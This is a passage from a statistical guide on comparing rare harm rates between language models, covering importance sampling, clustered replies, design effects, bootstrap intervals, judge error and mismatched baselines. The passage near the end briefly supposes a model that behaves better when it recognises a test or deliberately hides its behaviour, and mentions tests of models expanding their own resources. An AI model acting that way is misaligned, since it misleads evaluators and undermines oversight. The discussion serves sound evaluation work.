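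Interpolation also uses a less safe version of the model. The evaluator blends the two versions' token probabilities in different proportions and measures the harm rate at blends where harm is common. The evaluator then fits a line to the logarithm of that rate and extends it to the original model to estimate its harm rate. This needs no weights, but it assumes that the trend stays straight where the evaluator can't observe it. It can also fail if the original model's rare harmful outputs differ in kind from those of the less safe version.

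Importance sampling gives an average of weights, not a Poisson count, even though it starts with a number of harmful outputs. The 250 harmful outputs in the example reflect the proposal model's harm rate, so using them as x in the conditional binomial test would be meaningless. The weights can also differ enormously. One more harmful output with a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.0002 would double the estimate by itself. The estimate's uncertainty depends on the spread of the weights, while a Poisson count's uncertainty depends only on the expected count.

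Other rare-event methods have the same property. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but pause at intervals to copy promising partial replies and drop others. They adjust the weights to keep the total probability the same. Copies share their opening words, so the final replies aren't independent. They prove that the estimate is correct on average and approximately normal when the number of replies is large.

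The rule of three can't turn a zero from one of these methods into an upper bound, because the search may have missed the prompts that trigger the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied small models and single-token outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They note that importance sampling over prompts often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs, and so returns an estimate of zero.

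To compare two models by importance sampling, an evaluator needs a suitable proposal model for each. They can repeat each estimate several times to find the standard error of its logarithm, then combine the two standard errors into an interval for the rate ratio. If a few outputs with large weights account for most of either estimate, the interval will be unreliable, and the evaluator needs more outputs or a better proposal model.

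## When outputs are not independent

Suppose the 10,000 outputs in each category are 20 replies to each of 500 prompts. Some prompts are much more likely than others to elicit harmful replies, so replies to the same prompt tend to be harmful or harmless together. The earlier methods assume that all outputs are independent. Whether this assumption causes errors depends on which prompts the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about.

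*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 876 harmful requests with 20 replies to each. For 68% of the requests, the judge gave all 20 replies the same label. The model complied in 5.9% of replies overall, but in 45.9% of replies to copyright requests, which made up 13% of the requests.

### The same prompts or new ones

*New Report* (NIST, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The corresponding harm rates are the rate on these 500 prompts and the rate on new prompts of the same kind.

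For the 500 fixed prompts, let p_i be the harm rate on prompt i, p̄ the average of those rates, k the number of replies per prompt and N the total number of replies. If the replies to each prompt are independent of one another, the variance of the candidate's count is

$$\text{Var}(x)=N\bar p(1-\bar p)-k\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The first term is the binomial variance, so differences between prompts can only make the count less variable. If one prompt produces harmful outputs 40% of the time and the others never do, the expected count is 8 and its standard deviation is 2.2, compared with 2.8 for a binomial count. The rule of three also holds, because a sample with no harmful outputs is never more likely than if every prompt had the average rate. The earlier methods therefore work for this target, and are slightly conservative.

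When generalizing to new prompts, the unit of analysis is the prompt, and the evaluator has only 500 of them. If the candidate's eight self-harm events came from eight different prompts, the comparison is eight prompts to none for the baseline, and the one-sided p-value is 1/256, as before. If all eight came from one prompt, the comparison is one to none, and the p-value is 1/2. If the evaluator had happened to leave that prompt out, the candidate would have had no self-harm events.

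Eight events on one prompt are still strong evidence that the candidate is worse on that prompt, but they don't show that it is worse on self-harm prompts in general. The candidate gave 8 harmful replies out of 20 and the baseline gave none, so Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0016. Under Tarone's rule, this p-value needs no correction for the other 499 prompts, because they had no events and couldn't have produced a false positive.

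Testing output counts as if outputs were independent can cause many false alarms. Suppose two models are equally harmful. In a set of 500 prompts, each model has on average one prompt that draws harm in 40% of its replies, and different prompts affect each model. The baseline has no such prompt in 37% of experiments. In 61% of those, the candidate has at least five harmful outputs, which is enough for a significant result. The evaluator therefore wrongly concludes that the candidate is worse in at least 22% of experiments, even though the test's nominal level is 5%.

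In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers the fixed target suitable only when the particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test whose questions are published. The particular prompts similarly matter when a developer rechecks a list of known failures. But a developer's claim that its new model is no worse on self-harm is usually about new prompts.

### Effective sample size

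The usual adjustment for repeated sampling uses ρ, the correlation between two replies to the same prompt. This ρ is unrelated to the candidate's share of events in the conditional test. For a rare harm, ρ is close to the chance that a second reply to a prompt is harmful, given that the first one was.

With k replies to each prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\rho\bigr].$$

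The term in square brackets is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits it to the survey statistician Kish. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would estimate the rate with the same precision. With k = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so 10,000 outputs are equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.2% instead of 0.03%.

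More replies to the same prompts would barely help. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that any number of replies to one prompt is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. At ρ = 0.3 that limit is 3.3, and 20 replies are already worth 3.0. The evaluator should add prompts instead. The table shows the upper bound after zero events for four ways of dividing 10,000 outputs:

| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.3 | Upper bound at ρ = 0.3 | Upper bound at ρ = 1 |
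|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 4,545 | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| 500 | 20 | 1,493 | 0.20% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 326 | 0.9% | 3% |

These bounds are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no events. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves that two models with the same mean and correlation can differ in their chance of ever producing an event, no matter how many samples the evaluator takes.

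In the example, the upper bound after zero events depends on how harm rates vary between prompts, even when ρ is fixed at 0.3. If the rates vary smoothly, following a Beta distribution, the bound is 0.10%. If a few prompts each produce harmful outputs about 30% of the time and the rest never do, it is 0.18%. No other pattern with the same correlation gives a higher bound, so 0.2% is a reasonable cautious figure if ρ is 0.3.

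### The correlation is unknown after zero events

To estimate ρ, an evaluator compares how much harm rates vary between prompts with how much replies vary within each prompt. In a category with no events, both variances are zero, so the estimate is 0/0. For rare harms, ρ is defined by how often harm recurs on a prompt, which the evaluator can't measure without a prompt on which harm has occurred.

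Some software reports a value anyway. *When More Sampling Hurts* recommends setting negative estimates to zero, for example on benchmarks where models score close to the maximum. This is harmless for an ordinary accuracy score, but for a category with no events it would restore the 0.03% bound, the most optimistic one possible.

Borrowing ρ from another category is risky too. The job-search company Indeed estimated ρ for five models on mathematics and biology questions, using the difference in correctness between answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. The estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.89, and one model's estimate was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.58 in biology. The 42 fraud events would allow an estimate of ρ for fraud, but self-harm or extremism events could be much more concentrated on a few prompts.

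The evaluator can avoid the problem by bounding the share of prompts that produce any harmful output, instead of the share of outputs that are harmful. If 500 prompts with 20 outputs each produce no events, then at 95% confidence, at most 0.6% of similar prompts would produce a harmful output in 20 attempts. This bound holds for any ρ. It also applies to the harm rate per output, because a prompt's harm rate can't exceed its chance of producing at least one harmful output in 20 attempts.

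### Overdispersed backgrounds

Counts are overdispersed when they vary more than counts of independent events would. Babenov and Satunin tested how overdispersion affects the Li–Ma test and the three Bayesian rules they had compared on Poisson counts. They replaced the Poisson background with a negative binomial one, whose variance is its mean multiplied by 1 + κ. With 10 expected background events, an exposure ratio of 5 and no signal, they ran 100,000 simulated experiments at each value of κ, from 0.001 to 10.

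At small values of κ, the false-alarm rates matched those for Poisson counts. For all four methods, they began to rise at κ = 0.1 and kept rising up to κ = 10, so changing the prior does not prevent this. Babenov and Satunin plot the rates but do not list them. For large counts, the normal approximation gives a false-alarm rate of about 6% at κ = 0.1 and 12% at κ = 1 for a nominal 5% test.

For rare harms, 1 + κ is the design effect, so κ = (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt. With 20 replies per prompt, a correlation of 0.005 gives a κ of about 0.1. At ρ = 0.3, κ is 5.7 and the normal approximation gives a false-alarm rate of 26%. The simulation covered only a background of 10, so it doesn't measure the effect in zero-count categories, where a single harmful prompt can decide the result.

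### How much published evaluations understate their errors

Miller drew attention to this problem in language-model evaluation in 2024. Benchmarks often ask several questions about one passage of text, or translate one question into several languages. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for these groups:

| Benchmark | Unadjusted standard error | Adjusted standard error | Ratio |
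|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (translated mathematics questions) | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratio of 3.05 gives a design effect of 9.3, so DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they were independent.

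Even if each prompt is used only once, the outputs are not independent when the prompts are variants of one another. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions generated from each of a set of rules. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of around 130. Treating the questions as independent made p-values about three times too small, and none of the four closest pairs of top models differed significantly once the test used rules as the unit. Red-teaming prompts written from a template would have the same problem.

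Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones in tests of safety and political ideology. The true standard errors would then be about two to three times as large as reported. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a range of 40 to 60% from Messing's work, but the November 2026 version of Messing's paper gives 53 to 70%.

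Messing's figures mainly reflect the choice of judge and the wording of prompts, so they don't measure the effect of repeated sampling. Judge errors shared across outputs need a separate remedy. Messing criticises intervals that account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, the published intervals are of this kind, and they don't overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing's wider intervals, which also account for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, overlap for all 16. The published intervals may be reasonable for those fixed tasks, but readers usually take a leaderboard as a guide to other tasks too.

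### Comparing the models on each prompt

Pairing the models' results by prompt cancels the variation they share. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang reports that the gap between two models must typically be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 if the evaluator also averages many answers to each question.

Pairing can matter as much for harm counts. Suppose the fraud counts of 42 and 30 came from 10,000 different prompts, each answered once by each model. If both models produced harm on 25 prompts, then only the first model did on 17 others and only the second on 5, and the exact one-sided p-value is 0.008. If the models never produced harm on the same prompt, the split is 42 to 30 and the p-value is 0.097, the same as in the unpaired test. An evaluator who reports only the totals leaves out the overlap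 needed to distinguish these cases.

In a zero-count category, no prompt can draw harm from both models, so there is nothing to cancel. A paired test can use only the number of prompts on which the candidate had events. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations, provides a test that makes this easy to see:

1. For each prompt, subtract the baseline's score from the candidate's.
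2. Flip the sign of each difference at random, because either sign would be equally likely if the models were interchangeable.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the total is at least as large as the real one.

With no baseline events, every difference is zero or positive. The total is as large as the real one only when every nonzero difference keeps its sign, so if m prompts had events, the one-sided p-value is

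$$p=2^{-m}.$$

Twenty harmful replies to one prompt give the same p-value as one, because the number of harmful replies per prompt does not affect the result. Significance at the one-sided 5% level requires harmful replies to at least five different prompts.

The evaluator could then collect more replies from both models on the prompts where the candidate failed. With 1,000 new replies per prompt, this would show how much the models' harm rates differ on those prompts, and whether the baseline is really free of harm there or was only lucky. It wouldn't show which model is worse on the whole category, because the evaluator chose only prompts where the candidate had failed.

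A judge that grades severity on a scale would also give the paired test more usable data, since the two models' scores can differ on prompts where neither output counts as harmful. The test would then compare average severity instead of the rate of harmful outputs.

### One reply per prompt or a test on prompts

The simplest remedy is to use 10,000 different prompts and sample one reply to each. The design effect is then 1, and all the earlier methods apply to new prompts as well as the fixed ones. For a fixed number of outputs, this gives the most precise estimate of the average harm rate. However, the prompts must be truly different, and 10,000 of them can be expensive when experts have to write them.

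Larsen recommends more than one reply per prompt for identifying which prompts are dangerous, rather than for estimating an average rate. At a temperature of 1.0 (a setting that makes the model's replies fairly random), a single reply from Llama matched the prompt's usual label only 90.3% of the time. Errors on single prompts are tolerable when estimating an average rate because they cancel out over many prompts.

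Evaluators who have 20 replies to each of 500 prompts should keep all the replies and run the test with the prompt as the unit of analysis. Keeping only one reply per prompt would make a rare harm much easier to miss. Even if the 500 remaining replies were independent and none were harmful, the upper bound on the rate per output would be 0.6%.

The basic version counts each prompt as harmful if it drew at least one event, then applies the exact conditional test to the prompt counts. Both models need the same number of replies per prompt, because a baseline with 100 replies per prompt would have more chances to fail on each one than a candidate with 20. This version also treats a prompt the same whether one or all 20 of its replies were harmful, so it can miss a candidate that fails on the same prompts as its baseline but much more often. The sign-flipping test takes those differences into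 account when both models have events.

In general, the unit of analysis should be whatever the evaluator sampled separately. This isn't always the prompt, and may instead be a template or a source document. Kaplan, for example, wrote six paraphrases of each question in two of three test sets, and treated the questions, rather than the paraphrases, as independent.

### Resampling whole prompts

A bootstrap can also allow for clustering. The evaluator draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with replacement, keeps all 20 replies to each prompt drawn, and calculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these rates form the interval.

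Indeed tested this method and four alternatives by simulation, with a true accuracy of 70%. For 200 questions with five answers each, resampling whole questions gave 95.2% coverage. Also resampling the answers within each question gave 98.9% coverage, with intervals about 30% wider than necessary. Replacing the five answers with their most common one reduced coverage to zero, because a majority vote is more accurate than a single answer, so the interval was centred on the wrong value.

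These results don't extend to a category with no events. Resampling whole prompts still produces only zeros, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0, as it does with an ordinary bootstrap. Miller's adjusted standard error is also zero, since every score equals the average.

Bootstrapping the difference between the models hides the fault, because the candidate's events give the interval some width. The table shows the result for eight self-harm events on different numbers of prompts, with no baseline events:

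| Prompts with events | Events on each | Exact two-sided p-value | Bootstrap 95% interval, in events per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.008 | 3 to 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.125 | 2 to 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 to 20 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 to 24 |

The bootstrap interval correctly widens when the events come from fewer prompts. With events on only four prompts, however, it excludes zero even though the exact test is far from significant. A resample shows no increase only if it omits all four prompts, which happens 1.8% of the time. That is below the 2.5% allowed at the lower end, so the bootstrap indicates that the candidate is worse. The exact two-sided test needs events on at least six prompts to reach significance.

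*GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for adjusted standard errors. The example has ten times as many, but for a rare harm the number of prompts with events matters more than the total. The bootstrap is reasonable for fraud if the events are spread over dozens of prompts.

A Bayesian model can give an interval with positive width even after zero events. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in clusters and found that both the ordinary and the adjusted normal-approximation intervals had poor coverage on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every size. However, they drew the simulated data from that model's own priors, which favours it in the comparison.

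Their default priors give a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the harm rate for 500 prompts with 20 harmless replies each. The limit would be 0.03% if replies to the same prompt were independent and 0.6% if they were identical. Where the estimate falls between these limits is determined by their prior on the amount of clustering, not by the data.

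## When the baseline does not measure the right background

Besides independence, the on/off method from physics assumes that the control count measures the same background that occurs in the signal region. In a model evaluation, this assumption fails if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's outputs than on the other's, or if the two models ran under different conditions. A larger sample reduces chance variation but not these errors.

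### What physicists require of a control region

If signal events leaked into the control region, physicists would mistake them for background and underestimate the excess. An evaluation has the same problem if some of the baseline's outputs come from the candidate. Suppose a provider redirects 1,000 of the 10,000 baseline requests to the candidate, whose self-harm rate is 8 in 10,000. There is a 55% chance that those 1,000 outputs include at least one self-harm event, even if the baseline model never produces any.

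Physicists also need to know τ, the expected background count in the control region divided by the expected background count in the signal region. Cousins and colleagues define it this way in their study of three significance tests. For a telescope, τ equals the ratio of observing times only in the simplest case. In particle physics, it may also depend on simulated detector efficiencies.

Physicists can test the link between the control and signal regions. *HistFitter software framework for statistical data analysis* (2014) describes validation regions, which lie between the two. If the background predicted from the control region doesn't match the count in a validation region, the extrapolation to the signal region is suspect.

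For two language models, τ equals the ratio of outputs, N0/N1, only if the test conditions are equally likely to elicit harm. With 10,000 outputs from each model, if the baseline's prompts are half as likely to elicit harm as the candidate's, the baseline outputs count as only 5,000, and the effective τ is 0.5 instead of 1.

### Adding uncertainty in τ to the likelihood

Most work on the on/off problem, including that of Cousins and colleagues, treats τ as exact. *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* (Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells, 2020) leaves uncertainty in τ to other work.

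Spengler (2015), in *Significance in Gamma Ray Astronomy with Systematic Errors*, makes it a second nuisance parameter. Let B be the expected baseline count and a the unknown factor that converts it into the background, so that b = aB. The evaluator's best estimate of a is 1/τ, with a standard error of σ. The likelihood is then

$$L(\mu,B,a)=\frac{(\mu+aB)^{x}e^{-(\mu+aB)}}{x!}\cdot\frac{B^{y}e^{-B}}{y!}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left[-\frac{(a-1/\tau)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

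The first two factors are the usual Poisson probabilities. The third falls as a moves away from 1/τ. The profile likelihood refits both B and a for each possible excess μ, so a conversion factor that is slightly too low can account for part of an apparent excess. As σ approaches zero, the method becomes the ordinary on/off calculation. *Significance of an excess in a counting experiment* (2017) uses a similar model that multiplies the background by 1 + k, where k is the unknown fractional error in the background.

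Spengler simulated experiments without any signal to find out when the extra factor matters. The ordinary Li–Ma test stayed accurate as long as the relative error in τ was below about

$$0.1\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\tau}{y}}.$$

For fraud, with τ = 1, that limit is 2.6% with 30 baseline events and would be 0.26% with 3,000. Chance variation shrinks as the counts grow, so a fixed error in τ becomes a larger part of the total uncertainty. Spengler expects this to affect the planned Cherenkov Telescope Array, which should record about ten times as many background events as current telescopes.

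The formula gives no limit when y is zero, and Spengler tested it only with backgrounds of at least 100 events and errors of up to 15%. Errors that small matter little at low counts. For the self-harm counts of 8 and 0, a 15% uncertainty in the conversion factor lowers the profile-likelihood statistic only from 11.09 to 10.77. Evaluators have more reason to worry about errors of a factor of two or more. A normal distribution is a poor model for errors that large because it gives some probability to negative conversion factors. Using a normal distribution for the logarithm of the conversion factor avoids this.

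Cousins and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the error in the background is a known fraction, f, of the background. When f was above 10%, all three of their methods badly overstated very significant results. As a rough guide, they distrust any significance above 1/f standard errors. For an evaluator who knows the background only to within 50%, that limit is two standard errors.

### False alarms by the judge

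A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true harm rate is p, the judge flags outputs at the rate

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

For rare harms, this is close to sp + f, so even a tiny false-positive rate can produce most of the flags.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges by planting known errors in clinical tasks. If 5% of cases contained an error, 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct, but if 1% did, only 25% would be. Both figures imply that the judge's false-positive rate is about 3% of its sensitivity. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 300 of its warnings would be correct.

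Checking a judge on a few hundred harmless outputs can't rule out false positives as the explanation for all eight self-harm events. If the judge flags none of 500 harmless outputs, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. That rate would produce 60 false events in 10,000 outputs. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless outputs without a false positive.

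The judge flagged none of the baseline's 10,000 outputs, so its false-positive rate on outputs like those is at most about 3 in 10,000. Eight false alarms for the candidate would then be unlikely, unless the judge wrongly flags the candidate's outputs more often than the baseline's.

If sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same for both models, equal harm rates lead to equal flagged rates. The conditional binomial test is therefore still a valid test of equal harm rates, although false positives pull the estimated ratio towards 1.

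The test is invalid if the judge's error rates depend on how a model writes. For example, a candidate might repeat the user's request before refusing it, and the judge might misclassify the quotation as compliance. Suppose neither model ever produces self-harm content, but the judge wrongly flags 5 in 10,000 of the candidate's outputs and 0.5 in 10,000 of the baseline's. The one-sided test at the 5% level then finds the candidate worse 42% of the time with 10,000 outputs from each model, and more than 99% of the time with 50,000 from each.

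*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on other models' outputs, and attributes this to differences in language. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for one model, because a correction for judge error may not work equally well for both models. Errors may also differ by category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges disagreed more on some safety criteria than on others.

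### Harms that the judge misses

If the judge catches only a share s of harmful outputs, zero flags in N outputs gives an upper bound on the true rate of 3/(sN) instead of 3/N. If it catches half of them, zero flags in 10,000 outputs means the true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000.

Some judges miss violations far more often than they raise false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compared several judges with human labels. For Grok, Gemini and Fanar, missed violations outnumbered false alarms in every configuration. Fanar's ratio was about 14 to 1 with one prompt and 20 to 1 with another.

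The evaluator also has to allow for chance in the sensitivity estimate. If a judge catches 45 of 50 known harmful outputs, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is 80%. Using the lower figure raises the upper bound on the harm rate after zero flags from 3 to about 3.7 in 10,000. Each bound can be wrong in 5% of experiments, so the combined statement has only 90% confidence.

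A difference in the judge's sensitivity to the two models' harmful outputs can also create or hide a change. If the judge catches 80% of the candidate's harmful outputs but only 40% of the baseline's, the candidate will appear twice as harmful even if the two models are equally harmful.

### Two methods for correcting judge error

Two methods published in 2026 combine a small set of outputs labelled by people with a much larger set labelled only by a judge.

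Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerated rate, r. They estimate s and f from the human-labelled set and convert r into the flagged rate that it would produce:

$$q_r=\hat f+(\hat s-\hat f)\,r.$$

The model passes only if its flagged rate is below q_r by a margin. For a 5% risk of passing an unsafe model, the margin is

$$1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{q_r(1-q_r)}{n_J}+\frac{r^2\,\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-r)^2\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n_0}}.$$

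n_J is the number of outputs with only a judge's label, and n_1 and n_0 are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the human-labelled set. Suppose the tolerated rate is 25%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of other outputs. At the tolerated rate, the judge would flag 30% of outputs, so q_r is 30%. With 10,000 judged outputs and 100 human labels, 25 of them for failures, the margin is 5 points, nearly all of which comes from the human labels. The model therefore passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 25% of its outputs, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 19%.

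Feng and colleagues tried the method on two datasets of toxic or hateful comments and on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies. It kept the risk of a wrong pass near 5%. With a good judge, it passed more of the models that should have passed than a test on the human labels alone did. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's labels without modelling its errors, usually did even better. No method matched a test that was given the judge's true error rates.

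The method isn't suited to zero counts. If the judge flags none of 500 harmless outputs, the estimated false-alarm rate f is zero, and so is its variance. The margin is then calculated as if the judge could never raise a false alarm, just as the normal approximation gives a model with no events a harm rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. If the human-labelled set contains no harmful outputs, the sensitivity is 0/0, which is undefined. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds.

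Their formula for when a judge is worth using also implies that rare harms require a very low false-alarm rate, f. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and a model close to the tolerated rate, the judge's labels help only if f is below about 0.7 times the harm rate. If the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, the judge must raise fewer than about 0.7 false alarms per 10,000 outputs.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate p, s and f together by maximising a joint likelihood. Let n_11 be the number of harmful outputs in the human-labelled set that the judge flagged, n_10 the harmful ones that it missed, n_01 the harmless ones that it flagged and n_00 the rest. Among the outputs without human labels, the judge flagged m_1 and passed m_0. The log-likelihood is

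$$\begin{aligned}\ln L={}&n_{11}\ln(ps)+n_{10}\ln[p(1-s)]+n_{01}\ln[(1-p)f]\\&+n_{00}\ln[(1-p)(1-f)]+m_1\ln q+m_0\ln(1-q).\end{aligned}$$

With few human labels, the fit can produce implausible values of s and f. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict each to a 75% credible interval, calculated from the human labels with a flat prior. This adds some bias but reduces the variance. On a toxic-comment dataset and on SafeRLHF, the restriction lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that estimates the judge's errors separately at different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

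They also prove that when failures are rare, an error in the assumed false-positive rate causes most of the bias. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, this error biases the estimate about 10,000 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. The intervals can cause such an error. If a judge raises no false alarms on 500 harmless outputs, an equal-tailed 75% interval for its false-positive rate runs from 2.7 to 41 in 10,000. This interval excludes zero, even though zero is the rate observed in the sample.

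Both methods estimate the failure rate of one model. To compare two models, an evaluator would need human labels for outputs from each. For categories with only a few flags, people can more simply read all the flagged outputs.

### Different test conditions

Even with a perfect judge, the baseline's count can measure the wrong background. A different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can change how often a model refuses, and so can an external filter that runs with only one of the models. Tools can matter even more, because some harms are impossible without them. A baseline without a browser can't misuse one, so its count for that behaviour is zero no matter how many outputs it produces. The effective τ is then zero, and the comparison provides no evidence about the models.

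Turning step-by-step reasoning on or off can greatly change the baseline rate. Kaplan tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, would turn down chances to expand its own resources or influence. The unmodified model's responses counted as misaligned on 4.4% of the questions with reasoning on and 17.2% with it off. An evaluator who ran the candidate without reasoning and the baseline with it could therefore report a nearly fourfold increase even if the two models were identical.

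Comparing two models on the same prompts can still be unfair if the developer chose those prompts based on one model's behaviour. If the developer removes every prompt on which the baseline failed in a pilot, the baseline's low count partly reflects that selection. Choosing prompts because an earlier model failed on them, as OpenAI does for its challenging test sets, has the opposite effect and can make a new model look better than it is.

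A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which biases the comparison if one model recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose the candidate recognises half of the test prompts and never produces harm on those, while the baseline recognises none. A candidate that produces harm twice as often as the baseline in ordinary use would then have the same expected count in the test. Kaplan's questions looked like tests, but behaviour changed as much on the most test-like questions as on the others. This gives some reassurance about unplanned changes in small models, but not about a model that deliberately hides its behaviour.

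The baseline can also change during the evaluation, because providers update models without changing their names. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Evaluators can reduce this risk by fixing the model version where the provider allows it, and by interleaving requests to both models over the same period. In Kaplan's experiments, the same unmodified model's scores also varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances.

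For the self-harm counts of 8 and 0, a twofold error in τ changes the exact results as follows:

| Effective τ | One-sided p-value | 95% lower bound on the rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.00015 | 3.4 |

If the baseline's conditions were half as likely to draw out harm, the p-value would be ten times higher. The result would still be significant in a single one-sided test at the 5% level, but not in a two-sided test or after correcting for five categories. The two-sided interval has a lower bound of 1.7 at τ = 1, so it excludes equal rates unless error in the baseline brings the effective τ below 1/1.7, or about 0.59.

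An evaluator who is unsure of τ can average the p-value over plausible values of τ. Suppose the logarithm of τ has a normal distribution centred on τ = 1, with a 68% chance that τ is between 0.5 and 2. The average p-value for self-harm is then 0.022. If the standard error of the logarithm is 0.15, which is about a 15% error in τ, the average is 0.0045, close to the original 0.0039. Cousins and colleagues warn that such averages mix Bayesian and frequentist reasoning, so their false-alarm rates need checking.

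The evaluator can measure the effect of different conditions by running the same model under both sets. If the baseline model produced 30 fraud events under the old system prompt and 60 under the new one, the estimated factor would be 2, with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 3.1. This comparison works like a validation region. Applying the factor to self-harm would still assume that the system prompt affects self-harm and fraud equally, and the evaluator can't confirm that from a baseline self-harm count of zero.

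### Checks on the comparison

In a null test, the evaluator runs the baseline a second time and puts the results through the whole procedure as if they came from a new model. The true difference is zero, so significant results should be rare. Frequent ones suggest a fault such as changed settings, lost outputs or correlated replies analyzed as if they were independent.

In a zero-count category, both runs of a null test will probably show no events, so the test will pass whether or not the procedure works. The test is more useful in a category with some baseline events, such as fraud. Even there, it can't detect a judge that reacts to the candidate's style, because both runs have the baseline's style. To check for that problem, the evaluator could have the candidate rewrite harmless baseline outputs in its own words and see whether the judge flags the rewrites more often than the originals.

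A positive control is an output that the evaluator knows is harmful. Planting positive controls among ordinary outputs measures the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches all of 60, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on the share it misses. The planted outputs should resemble the models' real failures and match the style of both models, because a judge that catches blatant examples may miss subtle ones.

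People should also read every flagged output without knowing which model wrote it. The example table has only 88 flagged outputs. If they rejected three of the eight self-harm flags, the counts would become 5 and 0, and the one-sided p-value would rise to 0.031. If they rejected four, the p-value would be 0.063.

Reading the flagged outputs doesn't show what the judge missed. Reading 500 random unflagged outputs and finding no harm still wouldn't rule out a harm rate of up to about 0.6% among the unflagged outputs, which is far above the rates in question. The evaluator could instead lower the judge's threshold and have people read the most suspicious outputs it passed, although this would still miss harmful outputs that the judge rates as entirely innocent.

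Finally, the evaluator should set the categories and the rules for assigning outputs before counting. A message that urges someone to hurt themselves could count as harassment or self-harm. If three of the baseline's five harassment events were of this kind, counting them as self-harm would raise the baseline's self-harm count from 0 to 3, compared with the model's 8, and raise the one-sided p-value from 0.004 to 0.11. Either rule may be reasonable, but an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the counts can pick the one that gives the preferred result.

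### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan built null tests and positive controls into two studies. The first, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), measured how much output quality declines when developers make a model cheaper to run. A judge rated responses to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice on each prompt, then compared each cheaper version's rating with the average of the unmodified model's two ratings.

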